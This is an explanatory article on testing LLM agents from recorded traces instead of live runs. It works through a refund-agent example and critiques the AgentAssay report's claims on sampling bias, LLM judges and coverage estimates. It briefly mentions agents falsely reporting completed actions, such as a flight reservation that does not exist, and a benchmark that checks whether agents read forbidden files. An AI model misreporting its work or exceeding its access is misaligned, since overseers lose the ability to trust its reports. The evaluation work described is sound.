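# Testing LLM agents from recorded runs: which tests need no new model calls and which still need live runs

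## What does it mean to test an agent from its recorded runs?

An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model (LLM) decides, step by step, which actions to take for a user. The model only produces text. The software around it reads that text, carries out the requested actions, such as a database query or a payment, and feeds the results back to the model. Companies use agents to answer customers, write code and search for information, and they often change them by adding a sentence to the instructions, switching to a newer model or adding a tool. After each change, they need to check whether the agent still works. They can run it again many times, but every run costs money. Most agents already leave a detailed record of each run, which a team can examine without running the agent again. How far these records can replace new runs depends on the kind of test.

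### The agent loop and its record

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the main loop of OpenAI's coding agent, and most agents work in a similar way. The program assembles a prompt from its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's message, and sends it to the model. The model replies either with a final message for the user, which ends the loop, or with a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and gives its arguments. After a tool call, the program runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and queries the model again.

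Take a customer-support agent for an online shop, with four tools. `lookup_order` fetches the details of an order, `check_policy` returns the shop's refund rule for a given case, `issue_refund` pays money back, and `escalate` hands the conversation to a human employee. A customer writes that the headphones from order 4417 arrived broken and asks for her money back. One run on that message might look like this (the values are invented, costs included):

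| Step | Action and arguments | Tool | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call: order_id = 4417 | `lookup_order` | Headphones, $59.00, delivered 20 November | $0.004 |
| 2 | Call: reason = damaged, days_since_delivery = 6 | `check_policy` | Refund allowed, up to $100 | $0.005 |
| 3 | Call: order_id = 4417, amount = 59.00 | `issue_refund` | Processed, reference R-902 | $0.006 |
| 4 | Answer the customer | none | "I have refunded $59.00 for order 4417." | $0.007 |

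This is a trace, the stored record of one agent run, with its steps in order and its final output. The columns follow *AgentAssay*, a framework for testing agents. Varun Pratap Bhardwaj is the sole author of the software, for which he offers commercial licences, and of the March 2026 technical report that sets out its theory. In the report, a step is a tuple $s_i = (a_i, t_i, o_i, c_i)$ of action, tool, output and cost, and a trace is the sequence $\tau = (s_1, \dots, s_m)$. The tuple has no separate place for a call's arguments, so here they are listed with the action.

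A trace store is a collection of traces, each labelled with its input, its time and the agent version that produced it. An agent version is one combination of prompt, tools, model and orchestration code (the software that runs the loop), so changing a single word of the prompt creates a new version. A team could, for example, use these labels to retrieve every trace in which version 12 handled a complaint about damaged goods.

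Tools differ in what they keep. Assay's *Traces* documents the format of a separate product with a confusingly similar name, which stores each tool call and each result as one line of JSON, a common text format for data. Step 3 above would become:

```
{"type":"tool_call","id":"c3","tool":"issue_refund","arguments":{"order_id":"4417","amount":59.00},"timestamp":"2026-11-26T10:04:09Z"}
{"type":"tool_result","id":"c3","result":{"status":"processed","refund_id":"R-902"},"timestamp":"2026-11-26T10:04:10Z"}
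```

The format doesn't record the final message to the customer, so a tester can't check the agent's tone from such a file. The length of a trace is also a choice. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) builds on OpenTelemetry, a widely used standard for recording what software does, and treats one user message and one agent response as one trace. Testing a rule against refunding the same order twice in a conversation therefore requires joining several traces.

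### Why two runs on the same input differ

If another customer sends the same complaint about an identical order, the same agent version may well produce a different run. The most obvious cause is sampling. At each position, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable token.

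Setting the temperature to zero does not make runs repeatable on ordinary servers. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the contents of a batch can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. Because computers round as they go, $(a+b)+c$ can differ from $a+(b+c)$ in the last digit. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), that difference is enough to change which token is chosen when two tokens have nearly equal scores. Rounding is only part of the explanation. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) cites work at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, which found that the individual computations can be repeatable for inputs of a fixed shape, and that the variation users see often comes from the changing batches. Reusing cached computation is another cause. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) describes a deterministic mode in one serving system,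 SGLang, that operators have to switch on.

In an agent, these small differences can grow because each output becomes part of the next prompt. The tools also add variation. In *Chronicle*, a system for recording and replaying agent runs, Chawla and Koul (2026) note that tools may read data that has since changed, and that retries can alter how many times a step runs. If the first customer sent her message again tomorrow, `lookup_order` might return an order that already shows a refund.

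Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much runs differ when simulated tools always return the same result for the same arguments. Six models each attempted 19 tasks ten times, which gave 1,140 traces. To compare the order of tools in two runs, Yagubyan counted the edits needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided that count by the length of the longer sequence, and subtracted the result from one. The average score was 0.87, where 1 means the sequences are identical. Argument values at the same step overlapped less, with an average of 0.69. The final answers matched word for word less than 5% of the time.

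All the runs used temperature 1.0, so the experiment does not separate the effects of sampling from the numerical effects. In 60% of cases, the first divergence occurred in the first two steps, but this is less striking given that even the hard tasks averaged only three tool calls. Differences in arguments had no significant link to whether the agent got the task right. That result may not apply to a support agent. Searching for "alice" instead of "Alice" will probably find the same customer, but entering $95 instead of $59 would refund the wrong amount.

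An agent can succeed on an input in one run and fail on the same input in another, so its performance on that input is a success rate. A single trace is one sample from the runs the agent might have produced.

### Tests, checkers and regressions

A test of ordinary software runs the program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. An agent's output would almost never match word for word, so the test needs a more tolerant checker, which is a program, rule or model that reads a trace and returns a verdict. For example, a few lines of code could check that `lookup_order` came before `issue_refund` in the trace above, and that the refund did not exceed the price.

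Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* contains a similar worked example. It grades a refund conversation by using code to check for the required tool calls and a refund of at most $100, checking that the conversation stayed within ten turns, and having a second model judge whether the agent showed empathy. It also checks whether the refund exists in the system, which requires information outside the trace. Anthropic distinguishes the record of a run from its outcome, the final state of the world, because an agent can report that it booked a flight when the database holds no reservation. In the running example, the trace contains the reply "processed" from `issue_refund`, but a checker that reads only traces can't confirm that the payment system moved the money.

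A regression is a drop in quality, large enough to matter, from the baseline (the version now in use) to the candidate (the changed version that may replace it). Software teams usually look for regressions in a continuous integration and continuous delivery (CI/CD) pipeline, which automatically builds, tests and releases software whenever a developer submits a change. The deployment gate is the step that decides whether to deploy the candidate, block it or ask a person.

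An offline test evaluates stored traces without running the agent, while a live run executes the agent again and calls the model. The use of recordings in testing is older than LLM agents. Record-and-replay debuggers capture a program's execution and reproduce it later, web developers test their code against recorded HTTP responses, and auditors of business processes check event logs against rules.

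### What a live test costs

The cost of live testing is the number of scenarios times the number of trials per scenario times the price of a run. Results vary between runs, so each scenario needs more than a handful of trials to distinguish a real drop in performance from bad luck. Longer runs also cost more. Bolin explains that Codex sends the whole conversation again with each model call. If every step adds 1,000 tokens, a run of ten calls sends 55,000 tokens in total and a run of a hundred calls sends about five million. Providers can reuse the computation for the beginning of a prompt if it exactly matches the beginning of an earlier one, which makes the computing work grow roughly linearly with the length of the run.

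The AgentAssay report illustrates the problem with a pre-release check that runs 50 scenarios 100 times each. At $5 to $15 for a complex run on a leading model, those 5,000 runs cost $25,000 to $75,000. The runs in the report's own experiments were far cheaper and very short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model. The average cost per trial ranged from zero for two of the models to $0.0033 for Mistral-Large-3, and a check with 100 trials averaged about 29 cents. These averages are hard to reconcile with the total bill of $227 for 7,605 trials, which is about three cents a trial, or about nine times the highest average. Even at three cents a trial, the runs in the illustration are more than 150 times as expensive as those in the experiments.

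The illustration is still plausible, since an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls could well cost dollars per run. But another estimate in the report is $0.15 a run for a customer-support agent, or $750 for the same 5,000 runs. The invented agent above, at 2.2 cents a run, would cost $110. How much a team saves by testing offline depends heavily on which of these agents its own resembles.

### What "zero marginal cost" counts

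Offline testing is attractive because each additional test needs no new model calls. Assay lists replaying a trace at $0.00 and three milliseconds, compared with $0.01 to $1.00 and at least three seconds for a live call. The $0.00 covers another test on existing traces and excludes the cost of the original runs. That cost belongs in the testing budget if a team made the runs only to fill the trace store, but not if they served real customers, since the company would have paid for them anyway.

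Recording seems to take little time and storage. Chawla and Koul measured a median of 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes for each recorded model call, tool call or routing decision. At that rate, the refund trace, with four model calls and three tool calls, would take about ten kilobytes. But their benchmark consists of six small three-step agents, and an agent with long prompts could need much more space. Privacy may be a bigger problem. A recording copies prompts and tool arguments, which for a support agent include names, addresses and complaints, so Chawla and Koul remove sensitive values before storing anything. Engineers also have to write and maintain the checkers.

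Checking a recorded run with code costs almost nothing, but checking it with a model takes a new model call for every verdict, and the verdicts vary. This is still cheaper than running the agent again. In tests for *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images and tools, a model judged the same traces three times. The success rate it assigned to one agent varied by 1.89 percentage points between judgings, and the rate for another varied by 1.51. These small shifts did not change the ranking of the agents, but they could hide the difference between a baseline and a candidate that is two points worse.

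### The claim under examination

The AgentAssay report makes an unusually definite claim about which tests can work this way. It sorts six types of test by whether stored traces suffice:

| Test type | What it asks | Offline? | Claimed soundness | Claimed live cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage analysis | How much of the agent's possible behaviour do the traces exercise? | Yes | Lower bound | $0 |
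| Contract checking | Did a run break a stated rule? | Yes | Sound | $0 |
| Metamorphic relations | Do the outputs for two related inputs fit together as they should? | Yes | Sound (unbiased) | $0 |
| Mutation testing | Do the tests notice faults that somebody planted on purpose? | Partial | Evaluator only | About $0 |
| Regression detection | Is the candidate worse than the baseline? | No | Sound | Reduced |
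| Deployment gate | Should the candidate go live? | Hybrid | Sound | Reduced |

A verdict is sound if a team can trust it. A test's "violation" verdicts can be much more or much less trustworthy than its "pass" verdicts, but the table does not separate the two.

According to the report's summary, four of the six test types can run at no additional token cost. Its table has a plain "yes" for only three, so the fourth must be mutation testing, which the table marks as partial. On the package's download page, Bhardwaj lists mutation analysis with the other three, without that qualification, as something that can run on existing production traces at zero additional token cost. A diagram further down the page marks only coverage, contracts and metamorphic relations as free. Even for those three, the report's definition of an offline test requires the stored traces to come from the same distribution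 as live runs would.

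## When does a stored trace give the verdict a live run would give?

Bhardwaj calls a test "trace-first compatible" if stored traces alone can settle its verdict. Formally, there has to be a function $V$ that reads a set of stored traces, returns pass, fail or inconclusive, and satisfies

$$V(\text{query}(v,S)) = V^{\text{live}}(A_v,S).$$

In the equation's left side, $\text{query}(v,S)$ retrieves every stored trace in which version $v$ handled an input from the scenario set $S$. The right side is the verdict a team would get by running that version live on the same scenarios. The equation is guaranteed to hold only if the stored traces come from the same distribution as live runs.

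Live verdicts are themselves random, so the definition makes sense only as a statement about probabilities, namely that stored and live traces should lead to each verdict equally often. An agent that fails 5% of its runs will pass a test that demands 20 successes in a row about 36% of the time, so two live tests of the same version disagree in 46% of cases. Individual runs differ even more. In *Validation-Driven Deployment of LLM Inference Platforms for Agentic Workloads*, Gretz, Halfon and colleagues (2026) re-ran a coding agent on 80 recorded tasks. The tools it called on each turn overlapped only 20–30% with those in the recording, and at the 95th percentile the new run used up to five times as many input tokens.

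On that reading, the condition contains almost all of the claim's content. If the store holds complete traces of the right version, drawn from the same distribution as live runs, any test that only reads traces qualifies. Even regression detection would qualify once the store held enough traces from the candidate version.

Bhardwaj's Theorem 7.3 is meant to establish which tests can use stored traces instead of live runs. It assumes that the traces are independent draws from production traffic. From this he derives that coverage measured on the stored traces can't exceed what unlimited testing would reach, that a contract violation in a stored trace is a real violation, and that the measured share of violated metamorphic relations is right on average. His last result is that regression detection can't generally run from stored traces, because the candidate version has none yet. He says the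 theorem also covers mutation evaluation, but no part of it mentions mutation testing.

None of these results establishes the equality in the definition. Live runs could still produce violations when the store contains none, and an estimate that is right on average can be far off for a particular store. The results also differ in how much they depend on the assumption. A violation found in a stored trace counts no matter how the trace came to be stored, but a violation rate computed from an unrepresentative store can be badly wrong.

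### What the trace has to contain

Many recorders follow the conventions of OpenTelemetry, which leave out most of what a checker needs unless a developer asks for it. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* advises against capturing prompts and model outputs by default, because they are large and often sensitive. Tool arguments and results are optional too. For the refund trace, a default record would support some checks and rule out others:

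| Question | Fields the checker reads | In a default record? |
|---|---|---|
| Did `lookup_order` come before `issue_refund`? | Tool names and times | Usually |
| Which model answered? | Name of the responding model | Usually |
| Was the refund no larger than the price? | Tool arguments and results | No |
| Did the reply state the right amount? | Model output | No |

Recorders may also shorten long messages, so a promise made near the end of a conversation could be missing from the trace. The OpenTelemetry GenAI conventions are unfinished. They moved to their own repository in June 2026 and had no official release by late August (Wang, 2026, *OpenTelemetry GenAI semantic conventions*).

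Exgentic, an open-source framework that Gretz and colleagues extended, stores the complete input and output of every model call, along with the tool definitions, request settings, token counts and times. The team released 10,056 sessions containing 241,674 model calls. Of the six trace formats they compared, only this one kept enough structured content to resend the same requests to a model. But the released sessions omit failed retries, so a checker can't use them to count how often the agent had to try again.

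The sessions also come from benchmarks. Recording the full content of production traffic generally requires users' explicit consent, and Gretz and colleagues left it for future work. A company could easily end up with complete traces of artificial tasks and incomplete traces of its real customers' sessions, but the theorem requires traces that are both complete and representative.

Some gaps in a trace are hard to notice. Khare, who draws on his experience of building a recorder for coding agents, makes this point in *A trace is not evidence if you don't know what it missed*. A cryptographic check can show that nobody has altered a record, but not that the recorder captured every important event. For example, the recorder may miss what happens in a program that the agent starts. Recorders can also fail, and *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes one that by default logs its own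 errors and lets the agent continue. This protects customers from a faulty recorder, but it can leave gaps in the trace.

Traces also often lack the model's reasoning, since providers may hide it or return only a summary. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists a field for the number of tokens a model used for reasoning. That number might show that the support agent reasoned before paying a refund, but not whether it considered the $100 limit.

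Redaction can break a checker even when the missing text seems unimportant. If a recorder replaces every order number with the same placeholder, nobody can tell whether the agent refunded the order it had looked up. Giving each order number its own placeholder would preserve the comparison. Some checkers also need information that was never in the conversation. The judge in *MM-ToolSandBox* reads a list of each run's database changes, so a team that saved only the conversations couldn't repeat its verdicts.

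Missing data can make a checker fail a good run or pass a bad one. Suppose the agent must look up an order before refunding it. If the recorder missed the lookup, the checker reports a violation that never happened. If the recorder missed the refund, the checker passes a run that may have broken the rule. A better checker would return "inconclusive" when a field it needs is missing. This requires the trace to show what is missing, and Khare proposes labelling each important fact as observed, inferred, missing, truncated, redacted, reconstructed or unknown.

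### The right version and the right inputs

Traces with the same version label may come from different models, because providers change model weights and routing without notice, as Seyedkazemi Ardebili observes. In an example from Bhardwaj's report, a support agent routes 93% of tickets correctly on Monday and 71% on Wednesday, after the provider has silently updated the model. The company changed nothing, so the traces from both days would carry the same label, and their average would not give the accuracy of either model.

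OpenTelemetry has separate fields for the model a developer requested and the model that responded, such as `gpt-4` and `gpt-4-0613`. A team can split its traces wherever the name of the responding model changes. To detect an update that leaves the name unchanged, the team would probably have to run a small fixed set of inputs live at regular intervals.

Traces from a deliberately different version are a worse substitute for live runs. *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) calls the direct average over another model's traces severely biased. In simpler settings, statisticians correct for this by giving more weight to recorded runs that the new version would have been more likely to produce. According to *The Replay Gap* (2026), this correction fails for LLM agents because their actions are free text, and the old model almost never takes the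 actions the new one would. If the old version had a 10% chance of matching the new one at each of ten steps, it would follow the new version's whole path once in ten billion runs.

The recorded inputs must also resemble those in live traffic. Gretz and colleagues compared request lengths in several sets of traces with those in typical agent traffic on one of their deployments, about 2.2 million requests over four days. They measured the difference with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1. For input length, the distance was between 0.135 and 0.161 for their four benchmark captures and 0.223 for a public set of coding traces. None matched the traffic, and even a match in length would be weak evidence of similar inputs, because two requests of equal length can have entirely different content.

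Stored traces that mirror past traffic can still include too few of the cases a team needs to test. Last month's customers didn't ask about a product that launches next week, and few of them attempted refund fraud, though a team might care more about those attempts than about a thousand routine questions.

Teams may also choose traces in a way that depends on quality, for example by studying only conversations that customers rated. People tend to leave a rating when something delighted them or, more often, when something broke. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) cites a deployment where the ratings implied 34% quality and the corrected estimate was 83%.

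### Logs that keep some runs and drop others

Storage costs money, so many companies keep only part of their logs. Tail sampling selects which runs to keep after they finish, so it can favour those that engineers will want to investigate. An example configuration from OpenTelemetry keeps every trace with an error and a random share of all traces.

Suppose an agent completes 10,000 runs and 200 of them (2%) fail. The log keeps all 200 failures and 5% of the 9,800 successes, or 490. Of the 690 stored traces, 29% are failures. A team that computed the failure rate directly from these traces would overestimate it by a factor of more than 14.

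Bhardwaj's trace store invites this mistake. Its sampling operation draws uniformly from whatever is stored, and its labels do not include the chance that the log had of keeping each trace. If the team knows that chance, $q_i$, it can undo the sampling by giving each trace a weight of $w_i = 1/q_i$. With $y_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 for a success, the estimated failure rate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\sum_i w_i y_i}{\sum_i w_i} = \frac{200 \times 1}{200 \times 1 + 490 \times 20} = \frac{200}{10{,}000} = 2\%.$$

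Each failure counts once, because the log contains every failure, and each stored success counts as 20 runs. Dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights gives the Hájek estimator. Dividing it by the known total of 10,000 runs instead gives the older Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

In practice, the log wouldn't keep exactly 490 successes, but the estimate would typically be off by less than a tenth of a percentage point. A random sample of 690 runs would contain about 14 failures, and its estimate would typically be off by half a point. A log that favours failures is therefore more useful for estimating the failure rate than an unbiased log of the same size, provided the sampling probabilities were recorded.

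The example assumes that the software detects failures when the run ends. A crashed tool raises an error, but a refund of $95 instead of $59 looks like a success. If 80 of the 200 failures are silent like this, the log will keep only about four of them. The weighted estimate still averages about 2%, but it would typically be off by about 0.4 percentage points because it now depends partly on a few traces that each count for 20 runs.

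OpenTelemetry's *TraceState* specifies how to write the sampling probability into the trace, so that a trace kept with a probability of 1% counts as about 100 runs. Older stores may lack this probability. According to Elastic's *How we fixed head-based sampling in OpenTelemetry*, the major developer kits had no ready-made implementation until a few months before the article appeared. The probability can also change unintentionally. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* notes that an overloaded tail sampler might have to fall back on a simpler method.

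Guessing the probabilities afterwards works less well. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) tests this on a related problem, estimating how often a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer, using only cases with correct answers. The true rate over all cases was 50.7%. Weights from a simple statistical model gave 56.4%, which removed only 23% of the bias, and a more flexible model removed 34%. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production system for checking content quality that logs the probability of each audit when it happens. The system also caps extreme weights so that a few cases can't dominate the result, but this adds some bias.

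Weighting the stored traces can't correct for runs that had no chance of being stored. If customers who complain are also more likely to ask the company to delete their data, the remaining traces will make the agent look better than it is. For some checks, a team can avoid this problem by computing the result before the log discards anything. Datadog describes a setup that counts requests and errors before sampling, so the totals reflect all traffic even though it drops about 98% of the trace volume. A rule that takes little compute, such as a limit on refunds, could run at the same point.

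### Many traces from one customer

The theorem also assumes that the traces are independent. Suppose a store holds 1,000 traces, 20 from each of 50 business customers. Each customer tends to ask for similar things, so the agent tends to succeed or fail on all of them together. If the correlation between two outcomes from the same customer is $\rho = 0.5$, then with $m = 20$ traces per customer the 1,000 traces are worth only

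$$\frac{1{,}000}{1+(m-1)\rho} = \frac{1{,}000}{10.5} \approx 95$$

independent ones. The estimated success rate may still be right on average, but its margin of error is more than three times as wide as a calculation that ignored the grouping would suggest. A team can get a more realistic margin by resampling whole customers instead of single traces.

Bhardwaj acknowledges that trials may not be independent for other reasons. A provider may return a cached response to a repeated input, which makes the agent look more consistent than it is, or it may update the model halfway through a test. To counter caching, he varies the temperature and random seed across trials. But he defines an agent partly by its temperature, so the trials combine runs of several agents and don't cleanly measure any one of them.

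### When the checker is a model

Simple code can't answer many questions, such as whether a reply was polite or followed a vague instruction, so teams give them to an LLM judge, which uses tokens for every verdict. If judging a refund trace cost about as much as the agent's final model call (0.7 cents), judging the 690 stored traces would cost about $5, compared with about $15 for 690 new runs. The zero in Bhardwaj's cost column therefore applies only to checkers that call no model.

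Recent benchmarks have found high agreement when judges read saved traces. *iPrefBench* (2026), which tests agents that operate phones, re-scored all the traces in its main comparison with a second judge model, and the two judges agreed on 96.4% of task outcomes. In *SkillForgeBench* (2026), two runs of a judge each differed from human reviewers on about 3.5% of 941 decisions, roughly as often as they differed from each other. Repeatability varies more in *AURA-Eval* (2026), which covers judgements about risky actions. Even at temperature zero, all three runs of a judge agreed in 86.6% to 98.8% of cases, depending on the judge and the question.

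A judge's 4% error rate is still a serious problem when the agent fails only 2% of the time. If the judge misclassifies 4% of the successes and 4% of the failures in the 690 stored traces, it correctly flags 192 of the 200 failures on average, but it also flags 19.6 of the 490 successes. Each success stands for 20 runs, so these errors add 392 false failures to the weighted total. The estimated failure rate becomes 5.8%, almost three times the true rate, and about two thirds of the estimated failures are actually successes.

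If a team has measured the judge's errors against human labels, it can correct the rate. With $a$ as the share of successes the judge wrongly fails and $b$ as the share of failures it wrongly passes,

$$p = \frac{p_{\text{judge}} - a}{1-a-b} = \frac{0.0584-0.04}{0.92} = 2\%.$$

The corrected rate is very sensitive to $a$. If the team had measured $a$ as 3% instead of 4%, the corrected rate would be about 3%. Bhardwaj also warns that a judge's scores mix the agent's quality with the judge's own, but his formula multiplies the chance that the agent is correct by the chance that the judge is correct, which leaves out bad runs that the judge wrongly passes.

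He recommends averaging several verdicts from a model-based judge, which reduces random errors but not the ones the judge makes every time. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a judge's repeated verdicts on a benchmark of customer-service agents matched each other 98.2% of the time but matched the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark's scoring may be what is wrong. The same paper cites AgentRewardBench, a study of 1,302 web-agent traces in which rule-based scoring reported fewer successes than human experts did. To find out which is right, a team needs people to read some of the traces.

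Long traces seem to be harder to judge. For *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), human annotators labelled 200 runs of coding agents. LLM judges agreed well with them on narrow questions, such as whether the agent had read a forbidden file, but struggled to decide whether the agent had followed its instructions across a long log. *BabelJudge* (2026) describes further errors, including a preference for longer traces and a failure to notice wrong tool arguments. A judge that misses a wrong argument might approve a fluent conversation in which a support agent refunded $95 instead of $59. Code can compare those two numbers, so the judge is needed only for questions that code can't answer.

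The judge can also change over time, since it usually runs on a provider's model. If a team scored the baseline's traces in October and the candidate's in December, an update to the judge could explain a difference in scores. With saved traces, the team can rescore both sets using the current judge, which uses tokens but needs no new agent runs.

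## How much of an agent's behaviour do the stored traces cover?

Coverage is the share of a program that its tests run, measured for example in lines or in branches (the different ways the code can continue at a decision). Code coverage is less informative for an agent than for ordinary software. The support agent may run much the same code whether it pays a refund, refuses one or hands the customer to a human, because the model makes the choice. Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) conclude in *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* that there is no widely accepted standard for how much testing an agent needs. Teams rely on their own rules of thumb, such as a list of edge cases or a failure rate they consider acceptable.

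### Five measures and a small trace store

Bhardwaj proposes five measures that a program can compute by counting things in stored traces, without calling a model. Each gives a number between 0 and 1:

| Measure | Formula | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | $C_{\text{tool}} = T_{\text{used}}/T$ | Tools the agent called at least once, out of all its tools |
| Decision paths | $C_{\text{path}} = P_{\text{obs}}/P_{\text{est}}$ | Distinct paths in the traces, out of an estimated total |
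| States | $C_{\text{state}} = 1-e^{-S/\lambda}$ | Distinct states seen ($S$), relative to the number a developer expects ($\lambda$) |
| Boundaries | $C_{\text{boundary}} = B_{\text{tested}}/B$ | Extreme parameter values the agent has tried, out of all of them |
| Models | $C_{\text{model}} = M_{\text{tested}}/M$ | Models tested, out of those the agent should support |

A decision path is the sequence of actions and tools in a trace, without their arguments. Two runs that look up an order, check the policy, pay a refund and answer the customer follow the same path, even if one refunds the wrong amount. A state combines the agent's place in its workflow, its stored variables and a fingerprint of the recent conversation. Conversations can vary endlessly, so a developer has to group similar states before counting them.

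The overall score is the geometric mean of the five, which is the fifth root of their product. With the measures numbered in the order of the table,

$$C_{\text{overall}} = \sqrt[5]{C_1 C_2 C_3 C_4 C_5}.$$

Bhardwaj chose the geometric mean because it penalises imbalance. If four measures are at 1 and the fifth is at 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.82 but the geometric mean is 0.63.

Suppose the support agent's trace store contains 20 traces:

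| Path | Traces |
|---|---|
| `lookup_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, answer | 16 |
| `lookup_order`, `check_policy`, answer | 2 |
| `lookup_order`, answer | 1 |
| `lookup_order`, `lookup_order`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, answer | 1 |

The agent has used three of its four tools and never called `escalate`, so tool coverage is 75%. If the shop wants the agent to work with two models and all 20 traces come from one of them, model coverage is 50%.

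Path coverage is harder because nobody knows how many paths are possible. For an agent with an explicit workflow graph, Bhardwaj suggests listing every path up to some maximum length. Otherwise he uses Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area, including those they haven't seen. If the traces contain $d$ distinct paths, $f_1$ of them seen exactly once and $f_2$ exactly twice, the estimated total is

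$$P_{\text{est}} = d + \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} = 4 + \frac{2^2}{2 \times 1} = 6.$$

If many paths appear only once in the traces and few appear twice, many more probably remain unseen. Here the traces contain four of an estimated six paths, so path coverage is about 67%.

The other two measures need more than the paths. Boundary coverage depends on the arguments of each call, which many recorders omit by default. It can also miss the values that matter most. If `issue_refund` accepts amounts up to $10,000, the shop's $100 limit is at neither end of the range, and a developer would have to add it by hand. State coverage depends heavily on $\lambda$. Fifty distinct states give 63% if the developer expected 50 and 39% if she expected 100. Bhardwaj acknowledges that choosing $\lambda$ is circular, since a team has to test the agent to find out what to expect.

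Model coverage is limited when a team tests one version at a time, because all traces of one version should come from the same model. A team that wants to support four models can't get above 25% without pooling traces from several versions.

### Is measured coverage a lower bound?

In the first part of Theorem 7.3, Bhardwaj states that coverage measured on stored traces can't exceed what unlimited testing would reach, and that the two become equal as the store grows. His proof relies only on the property that adding a trace never lowers coverage.

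Coverage of tools, boundaries and models can only rise as traces are added, because their totals are fixed. Once the agent has called `escalate`, no later trace can undo that. A recorder that misses a call can only make the figure too low, so the team can still say that the agent has used at least 75% of its tools. If the traces all come from customers, though, coverage levels off at what customers happen to trigger, and a tool that none of them needs will stay unused however many traces are stored. Coverage of states can also only rise, as long as nobody changes $\lambda$.

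It does not hold for paths, because new traces also change the estimated total. Here is what the 21st trace could do to the example:

| The 21st trace | $d$ | $f_1$ | $f_2$ | Estimated total | Path coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 67% |
| Follows a new path | 5 | 3 | 1 | 9.5 | 53% |
| Repeats a path seen once | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4.25 | 94% |
| Repeats the path seen twice | 4 | 2 | 0 | Undefined | Undefined |

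If the new path includes `escalate`, tool coverage rises from 75% to 100% while path coverage falls from 67% to 53%. If the path uses only familiar tools, the overall score can fall as well. Under a release rule with a minimum score, a version could then go to manual review because the team has learned more about it. In the last row, the formula divides by zero.

In his proof of Theorem 7.3, Bhardwaj claims that coverage never falls, but under the earlier theorem he cites for this, a new path can temporarily lower path coverage. He considers these dips negligible once a team has seen about 20 distinct paths, which seems roughly right for new paths. With 20 paths, 12 seen once and 3 seen twice, path coverage is 45%, and one new path lowers it to 43%. But he overlooks that path coverage also falls when a run repeats a path seen twice. In the same example, that lowers $f_2$ from 3 to 2 and path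 coverage from 45% to 36%.

The theorem's inequality holds only trivially for paths. If the number of paths is finite, unlimited testing would eventually find them all, and no measured share can exceed 100%. The inequality does not establish that a team's traces contain at least 67% of the agent's possible paths, which would be more useful to know. Chao1 tends to underestimate the total number of paths, which makes path coverage look too high.

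Chao1 can greatly overestimate path coverage. Suppose 97% of an agent's runs follow one path, ten rarer paths share 2% of the runs equally, and a thousand very rare paths share the remaining 1%. After 1,000 runs, a team would typically have seen about 20 of the 1,011 paths, 13 of them once and 3 of them twice. Chao1 would put the total at about 48 paths and coverage at just over 40%, when the true coverage is 2%. The very rare paths almost never appear twice, so the counts give the formula little information about how many there are. If an agent can retry a tool any number of times, the number of possible paths is unlimited and any finite estimate is too low.

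*Assessing Reliability of Statistical Maximum Coverage Estimators in Fuzzing* (2025) compares twelve estimators for fuzzing, which tests software with large numbers of automatically generated inputs. The choice of estimator matters a lot in small stores. A common correction to Chao1 avoids the division by zero by replacing the second term with $f_1(f_1-1)/(2(f_2+1))$. This changes the estimated path coverage of the original 20 traces from 67% to 89%. The new path still lowers it, to 77%.

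### How often will the next run do something new?

A team can avoid estimating the total by asking how likely the next run is to follow a path that isn't in the store. The Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of paths seen exactly once, divided by the number of runs $n$:

$$\hat{U} = \frac{f_1}{n} = \frac{2}{20} = 10\%.$$

Alan Turing developed the method while breaking Enigma codes. *STADS* (2018) applies it to fuzzing by treating each kind of program behaviour as a species, an idea that *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) credits to Böhme. In the example with 1,011 paths, the estimate is $13/1{,}000 = 1.3\%$, and the unseen paths do account for about that share of runs. The same traces therefore give a good estimate of this share, even though their estimate of path coverage was far off. Whether 1.3% is small enough depends on what the agent might do in those runs.

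The Good–Turing estimate is rough when it rests on only two paths. It also requires the stored traces to be representative of all runs, because it depends on how often each path occurred, whereas tool coverage depends only on whether a call ever happened. In a log that keeps every failure but only 5% of the successes, a successful path that customers took 20 times would appear about once, and the team would mistake it for a rare one.

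*Assurances in Software Testing* explains that in fuzzing, if no test has exposed an error so far, the Good–Turing estimate is also an upper bound on the chance that the next input will expose one. A first error would be a new kind of behaviour, so it can't be more likely than new behaviour in general. This reasoning fails for decision paths. An agent that refunds $95 instead of $59 still follows the most common path in the store, so its chance of making an error could be much higher than 10%.

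Including the arguments in the path would fix this, but Yagubyan found that arguments vary more between runs than the sequence of tools does. In a support agent's traces, every customer order has its own number, so almost every path would be unique and the Good–Turing estimate would be close to 100%. A sensible compromise is to record a few facts about the arguments, such as whether the refund matches the price, so that a wrong refund counts as a new path. This only works for the kinds of error a developer has thought of in advance.

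### Coverage of instructions and of code

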